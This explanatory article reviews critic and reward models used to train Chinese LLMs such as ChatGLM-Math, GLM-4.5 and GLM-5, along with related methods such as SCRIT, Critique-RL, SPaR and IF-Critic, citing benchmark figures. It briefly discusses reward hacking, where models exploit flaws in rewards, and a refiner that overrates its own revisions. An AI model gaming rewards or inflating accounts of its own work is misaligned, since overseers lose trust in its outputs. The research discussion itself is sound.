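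| Model | Before | Right or wrong result only | Using reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 | 63.0 | 62.2–64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.0 | 53.7 | 53.9–54.1 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 25.4 | 25.7 | 25.4–26.5 |

For the two Qwen models, checking the final answer gave almost all of the benefit. LLaMA3.1-8B gained little from any of the methods, so the model being trained mattered far more than how the pairs were chosen. Pang and colleagues had also checked only final answers, and over four rounds they raised Llama-2-70B-Chat's score on GSM8K from 55.6 to 81.6 per cent.

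A matching program could therefore probably have produced much of ChatGLM-Math's improvement on problems with a single numerical result. Math-Critique is more likely to have helped where matching is difficult. The Chinese exam questions may be one such case, because Xu and colleagues didn't put the answers from the exam papers into a standard form.

### Where the supervision came from

Xu and colleagues call their method "Self-Critique". The "self" refers to the shared origin of the chatbot and Math-Critique, which were both built from the ChatGLM3-32B base model. The chatbot also learns from answers that it wrote itself, and after each round, the improved chatbot can become the starting point for a new critic. However, a separately trained model reviews the answers, using a reference answer, so the chatbot does not critique its own work.

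The claim to need no human annotators or external models is harder to defend, because much of the supervision came from outside this model family. Math-Critique learned from human labels and from labels produced by CritiqueLLM, which had learned to grade by imitating GPT-4. GPT-4's judgement therefore shaped Math-Critique indirectly, even though selecting the chatbot's training data did not require GPT-4.

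Xu and colleagues can fairly call the human labelling a one-time effort, since the models carry out every later round without new labels. But this effort doesn't cover the reference answers that Math-Critique needs for every new question. These are easy to get from exam papers and public datasets, but only because teachers and other people have already solved the problems. An unsolved problem would have no reference answer, and Xu and colleagues did not test how well Math-Critique grades without one.

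### Use in ChatGLM and GLM-4

Xu and colleagues report that Zhipu used related techniques in its online ChatGLM service and in developing GLM-4, its main model of 2024. They called the method a component in GLM-4's development in the April 2024 version of their paper, and called it "key" in the November version.

Zhipu's report *ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists ChatGLM-Math among several techniques behind GLM-4. In June 2024, GLM-4 still trailed the latest GPT-4 Turbo on AlignBench mainly in mathematics, where it scored 7.89 against 8.32, and Zhipu was still using self-critique to improve its mathematics. GLM-4's score on MATH had risen from 47.9 in the January version to 61.3 in the May version. Zeng and colleagues do not say how much of this gain came from the critic, and Zhipu had also improved the model's pre-training over the same months.

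## Whether critiques improve answers, and what later research found

ChatGLM-Math's training used Math-Critique's scores but not its written comments. Ke and colleagues tested CritiqueLLM's critiques as advice in both versions of their paper, by having ChatGPT read them and then rewrite its answers.

### The revision experiment

ChatGPT answered questions from AlignBench, a critic assessed each answer without a reference answer, and ChatGPT used the critique to revise its answer. GPT-4 then scored the original and revised answers from 1 to 10, using a reference answer for comparison. The critics were ChatGPT itself, GPT-4 and CritiqueLLM, which had 66 billion parameters in the 2023 test and 6 billion in the 2024 test.

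| Source of the critiques | Average score, 2023 | Average score, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original answers) | 6.368 | 6.385 |
| ChatGPT | 6.264 | 6.300 |
| GPT-4 | 6.448 | 6.545 |
| CritiqueLLM | 6.532 | 6.530 |

CritiqueLLM's critiques raised the average answer score by about 0.15 points in both the 2023 and 2024 tests. In 2023, this was a total of 41 extra points across 250 questions. Its critiques helped more than GPT-4's in 2023 and very slightly less in 2024, so neither model is clearly better. ChatGPT's critiques of its own answers made them slightly worse.

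The experiment did not test whether ChatGPT could improve its answers without a critique, so some of the gain could come from having a second attempt. GPT-4 was also an awkward choice of grader because it had written the critiques used to train CritiqueLLM. If ChatGPT corrected the kinds of faults that GPT-4 tends to criticise, GPT-4 would probably raise the score even if people did not prefer the new answer.

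The averages also hide large differences between tasks. These are the 2023 scores:

| Category | Original | After GPT-4's critiques | After CritiqueLLM's critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional knowledge | 6.044 | 6.444 | 6.733 |
| Open-ended questions | 7.038 | 7.154 | 7.615 |
| Fundamental language ability | 6.243 | 6.568 | 6.595 |
| Writing | 7.000 | 7.219 | 7.250 |
| Chinese understanding | 6.118 | 6.647 | 6.176 |
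| Role play | 7.276 | 7.172 | 7.310 |
| Mathematics | 6.057 | 6.143 | 5.971 |
| Logical reasoning | 5.345 | 4.345 | 4.483 |

Both critics made answers to logical reasoning questions much worse. Ke and colleagues read through the failures and found that CritiqueLLM had written misleading critiques of the reasoning steps.

In the 2024 version, CritiqueLLM's critiques lowered the average score for logical reasoning from 5.318 to 5.136 and for mathematics from 6.160 to 6.000. These averages are consistent with there being only 22 logical and 25 mathematical questions. If so, each fall is about four points in total, and a couple of unlucky revisions could account for it. GPT-4's critiques lowered the logical reasoning score much further, to 4.455. Scores also fell outside reasoning, with Chinese understanding dropping from 6.000 to 5.315 after CritiqueLLM's critiques.

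Grader bias does not easily explain the drop in logical reasoning scores, because GPT-4 gave lower scores to answers revised using its own critiques. It had a reference answer when grading but not when writing the critiques.

### Why selecting answers is easier

ChatGLM-Math's gains in mathematics are consistent with these results because its critic, Math-Critique, had an easier task. It could compare each answer with a reference and only had to recognise which answers were good. If it rejected a good one, the researchers lost one training example out of thousands. A critic that advises on revisions without a reference must judge whether the answer is wrong, find the mistake and explain it well enough for another model to correct it. If the critic is mistaken, the other model may replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

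Even without a reference, a mediocre critic can help select good answers when revising answers in response to its critiques brings no overall improvement. Suppose a critic reads 100 answers, 60 of them right, and objects to 20 wrong answers and 15 right ones. If the chatbot revises those 35 answers, fixing 10 wrong ones and spoiling 10 right ones, the total number of right answers is still 60. A developer who instead discarded the 35 answers would keep 45 right and 20 wrong, raising the share of right answers from 60 to 69 per cent.

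### SCRIT

CritiqueLLM learned to imitate GPT-4's critiques, but its training didn't check whether following them led to better answers. Later researchers made that check part of training.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, did so with a method called SCRIT. Most of them worked at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, or on Alibaba's Qwen team. They found that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, when it judged mathematical solutions unaided, tended to approve wrong ones, a habit they called "rubber-stamping". They therefore gave it a reference while it wrote the training critiques and removed the reference afterwards, much as Ke and colleagues had done with GPT-4 in 2023. But here the model that wrote the critiques was also the one that learned from them:

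1. Seven models solved problems from a set of 452,000 with known answers. The researchers kept problems with at least one right and one wrong solution, which gave them 665,000 solutions to criticise.
2. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct studied a correct solution to the same problem, then went through the other solution step by step, stopping at the first error and writing a corrected version.
3. The same model checked the corrected version without the reference. If it found a mistake, the researchers discarded the critique. About half survived.
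4. They trained the model on 170,000 of the surviving critiques, with the reference solutions left out.

Step 3 is a weak check because it relies on the same unaided judgement that had led to rubber-stamping. It still helped in a smaller experiment, where leaving it out lowered the model's score for locating errors by 3.0 points and its accuracy in correcting them by 0.8.

The main test covered eight sets of mathematical and scientific problems. The critic had to correct a solution, and the table gives the percentage of cases in which its correction reached the right answer. The table also includes OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, for comparison.

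| Solutions under review | Before SCRIT | After SCRIT | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 39.7 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| A balance of right and wrong | 57.7 | 62.1 | 65.7 |
| The model's own | 61.7 | 62.9 | 65.8 |

The largest gain came on the set where every solution was wrong, so the critic could not turn a right answer into a wrong one. On the model's own solutions, the closest of the three sets to real self-correction, the gain was only 1.2 points. Nearly two-thirds of the gain on the balanced set came from one of the eight tests, MMLU-STEM, where accuracy rose from 42.1 to 64.7 per cent.

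Averaged over the three rows, the untrained model scored 53.0 per cent. Training on critiques written without references raised this to 55.1, and training on critiques written with references raised it to 58.3. References therefore accounted for about three of the five points gained, even though the finished critic worked without them.

### Critique-RL

In SCRIT, the critic wrote the corrected solution itself. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), from Fudan University and ByteDance, separated criticism from correction, as in the ChatGPT experiment. One model, the actor, answered a question, a critic commented, and the actor revised its answer. The researchers trained only the critic, using reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely.

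They first tried the obvious reward, one point whenever the revised answer was right. This produced an overcautious critic that mostly encouraged the actor to keep its original answer. They also tried a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong answer but only 0.2 for preserving a right one. That critic intervened too often, leading the actor to fix more errors but also to abandon more correct answers. Under each reward, the critic got better at recognising one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at recognising the other.

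Critique-RL therefore trains the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic earns a point if its verdict on the original answer is correct, whatever the actor does next. In the second, the reward is:

Reward = R + β₁V − β₂D

R is 1 if the revised answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. V is 1 if the critic's verdict on the original answer was correct and 0 otherwise. D measures how far the critic has moved from its first-stage version, and the two β settings control how much V and D count. The critic thus learns to give useful advice while keeping its first-stage ability to judge answers.

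The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-7B, which served as both actor and critic. AQuA is a set of multiple-choice word problems. The CTRL method rewards the critic only for the outcome of the revision.

| Critic | MATH, after revision | GSM8K, after revision | AQuA, after revision | Correct verdicts on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 75.7 | 63.4 | – |
| Trained on example critiques | 51.8 | 78.8 | 59.5 | 67.6 |
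| CTRL | 53.9 | 81.4 | 65.0 | 71.4 |
| Critique-RL | 58.4 | 87.7 | 65.8 | 85.2 |

The method in the second row is the closest to CritiqueLLM's training, and it also helped on some tasks and hurt on another. Critique-RL improved results on all three tasks, though only slightly on AQuA. Every method did better when the researchers told the critics which answers were wrong, so deciding whether an answer needed fixing was a large part of the difficulty.

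These gains are much bigger than ChatGPT's in 2023, but the actor was a small model with plenty of room to improve, and the researchers had trained it to follow critiques. SCoRe, which trains one model to correct itself, came within two points of Critique-RL without a separate critic, reaching 56.5 per cent on MATH with the same base model. One advantage of Critique-RL is that the finished critic can work with other actors.

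Some results with other actors raise doubts about what the critiques contribute. With a reasoning model from DeepSeek as the actor, Critique-RL raised accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems, from 21.6 to 30.4 per cent. The critic trained only on examples raised it to 29.8 per cent, although only 24 per cent of its verdicts were correct. That critic is very unlikely to have been finding the errors, so most of the gain probably came from giving the actor a second attempt.

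Xi and colleagues also tested their critic on news summaries, which have no single right answer. The average score from a reward model rose from 19.69 to 20.81 with the trained critic, and to 19.94 with an untrained one. The same reward model also provided the training signal, so the critic may have learned what that particular model scores highly. The ChatGPT experiment has the same weakness.

### Later critics at Tsinghua and Zhipu

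Several researchers from the two projects at Tsinghua and Zhipu then turned to the problem of following instructions with many requirements. A user might ask for a 300-word story that mentions a lighthouse and ends with a given sentence. A critic can check each requirement separately without first solving a hard problem.

*SPaR* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used revisions to make training data. Xiao Liu, Yuxiao Dong, Jie Tang and Minlie Huang worked on both SPaR and the earlier CritiqueLLM. A model called the refiner judges another model's answers and rewrites those that break the instructions, trying several revisions until it approves one. The failed answer and its revision then form a pair for DPO.

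ChatGLM-Math had made its pairs of good and bad answers from separately sampled answers, which can differ in many irrelevant ways. Cheng and colleagues showed that such differences can harm training. They trained a model to begin and end stories with set sentences. The model improved when the good and bad answers contained the same story and differed only in the required sentence, but it became worse at the task than before training when they contained different stories.

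After three rounds of SPaR, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's average on IFEval, a test scored by a program, rose from 77.9 to 81.8 per cent, and GLM-4-9B-Chat's rose from 74.2 to 79.1. But the final refiner overrated its own revisions. It judged 90.5 per cent of them successful, while GPT-4o judged 79.0 per cent successful. It did not overrate revisions written by the refiner from before the three rounds, judging 71.0 per cent of those successful against GPT-4o's 73.5. By the final refiner's judgments, the success rate therefore rose by 19.5 percentage points, a large overestimate compared with the 5.5-point rise by GPT-4o's.

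In *IF-CRITIC*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained a critic whose verdicts serve directly as rewards. Four of them, Bosi Wen, Pei Ke, Aohan Zeng and Minlie Huang, had worked on CritiqueLLM, and the team sorted its training instructions by CritiqueLLM's task types. Unlike CritiqueLLM, IF-Critic is a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and its example critiques came from DeepSeek-R1 instead of GPT-4.

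One model turns the instruction into a checklist, and IF-Critic explains and marks each item as met or not met in a single pass. The reward is the share of items met. Wen and colleagues also filtered the example critiques more strictly than Ke and colleagues had:

- Two other models checked each explanation, which removed 11.3 per cent of the data.
- Computer programs measured lengths, because language models count badly.
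- DeepSeek-R1 wrote five critiques of every answer, and the researchers dropped a verdict if fewer than three-quarters of the critiques agreed on it.

Removing the length check hurt results more than removing any other single filter. IF-Critic's F1 score, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms, averaged 0.866 across four tests, just above Gemini 3 Pro's best result of 0.857. Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini did better than IF-Critic on Multi-IF, the only one of the four tests where a program produced the labels.

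IF-Critic worked well as a source of rewards for reinforcement learning. On SysBench, which GPT-4o graded, training with it raised the share of instructions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct followed in full from 35.7 to 66.8 per cent. Rewards from QwQ-32B, a larger general model, raised the share to 59.3 per cent, and each training step took about three times as long as with IF-Critic. The gains were smaller but still clear on Multi-IF, which a program marked. In the third turn of a conversation, accuracy rose from 51.4 to 58.8 per cent with IF-Critic and to 52.6 per cent with QwQ-32B.

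### Rewards in GLM-4.5 and GLM-5

Zhipu's later reports describe critics as one source of rewards among several. For mathematics, code and science, *GLM-4.5* (2025) emphasises rewards based on checking the model's output with a program or against a known answer. Coding agents had to pass software tests, and search agents had to find the right final answer. In the harder stage of reasoning training, the researchers used only problems with verified answers.

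For instruction following, they combined fixed rules, a reward model and a "critique model". They credited this mixture with reducing reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in the reward instead of doing the task better. They saw no clear sign of it in roughly the first 1,000 training steps. Human annotators still compared answers to provide training data for a reward model used in more general tasks.

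*GLM-5* (2026) gives fuller reasons for such a mixture. Rules are precise but cover only what a programmer can specify. Outcome reward models give steady scores and are efficient to train with, but the chatbot can more easily learn to exploit them. Generative reward models, which are language models that produce a score or a structured evaluation, are harder to exploit but less consistent. GLM-5's general training used all three. It also used answers by human experts, because training only on model-written answers tended to make the style wordy and formulaic.

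To train GLM-5 in reasoning, Zhipu used "judge models or evaluation systems" to mark each result only as right or wrong. It chose problems that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that stronger models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could. So Zhipu was still using outside models to help shape its training.

Neither account describes these rewards as a continuation of CritiqueLLM or ChatGLM-Math. A generative reward model does much the same job as CritiqueLLM, but many laboratories were working on such models by then, so the similarity is not evidence that one was developed from the other.

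### Feedback and oversight

Critics have become more useful as a source of scalable feedback since the ChatGPT experiment. IF-Critic provided a reward for each of 32 attempts at every instruction, far more than people could grade, and the trained models improved on a test that did not rely on another model to judge answers. This worked for requirements that a critic could check one by one. In mathematics, SCRIT and Critique-RL also needed no person to grade each answer, but they needed problems with known answers. The SPaR refiner overrated its own revisions, which shows that critics still need outside checks too.

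The evidence for scalable oversight is much weaker. Both Tang and colleagues and Xi and colleagues say their critics contribute to it. Tang and colleagues argue that SCRIT qualifies because it needs only reference solutions, not correct critiques, from people. This saves expert labour, but if a problem has a reference solution, somebody can already check answers to it. The method also produced less training data as problems got harder. About 92 per cent of the critiques passed the model's own check on GSM8K's school problems, but only 27 per cent did on olympiad problems.

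Oversight would require a critic to supervise a model more capable than itself. Xi and colleagues tried this by pairing their 7-billion-parameter critic with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Revision raised the larger model's accuracy from 79.1 to 80.3 per cent on a 500-problem version of MATH, and from 21.4 to 23.5 per cent on TheoremQA.

On TheoremQA, 46.6 per cent of the critic's verdicts were correct, twice the rate of the critic trained only on examples. A critic that rejected every answer would have been correct nearly 79 per cent of the time, because that share of the larger model's original answers were wrong. The critic missed about 40 per cent of the wrong answers even if all its correct verdicts were rejections, and closer to two-thirds if it recognised most of the right answers.
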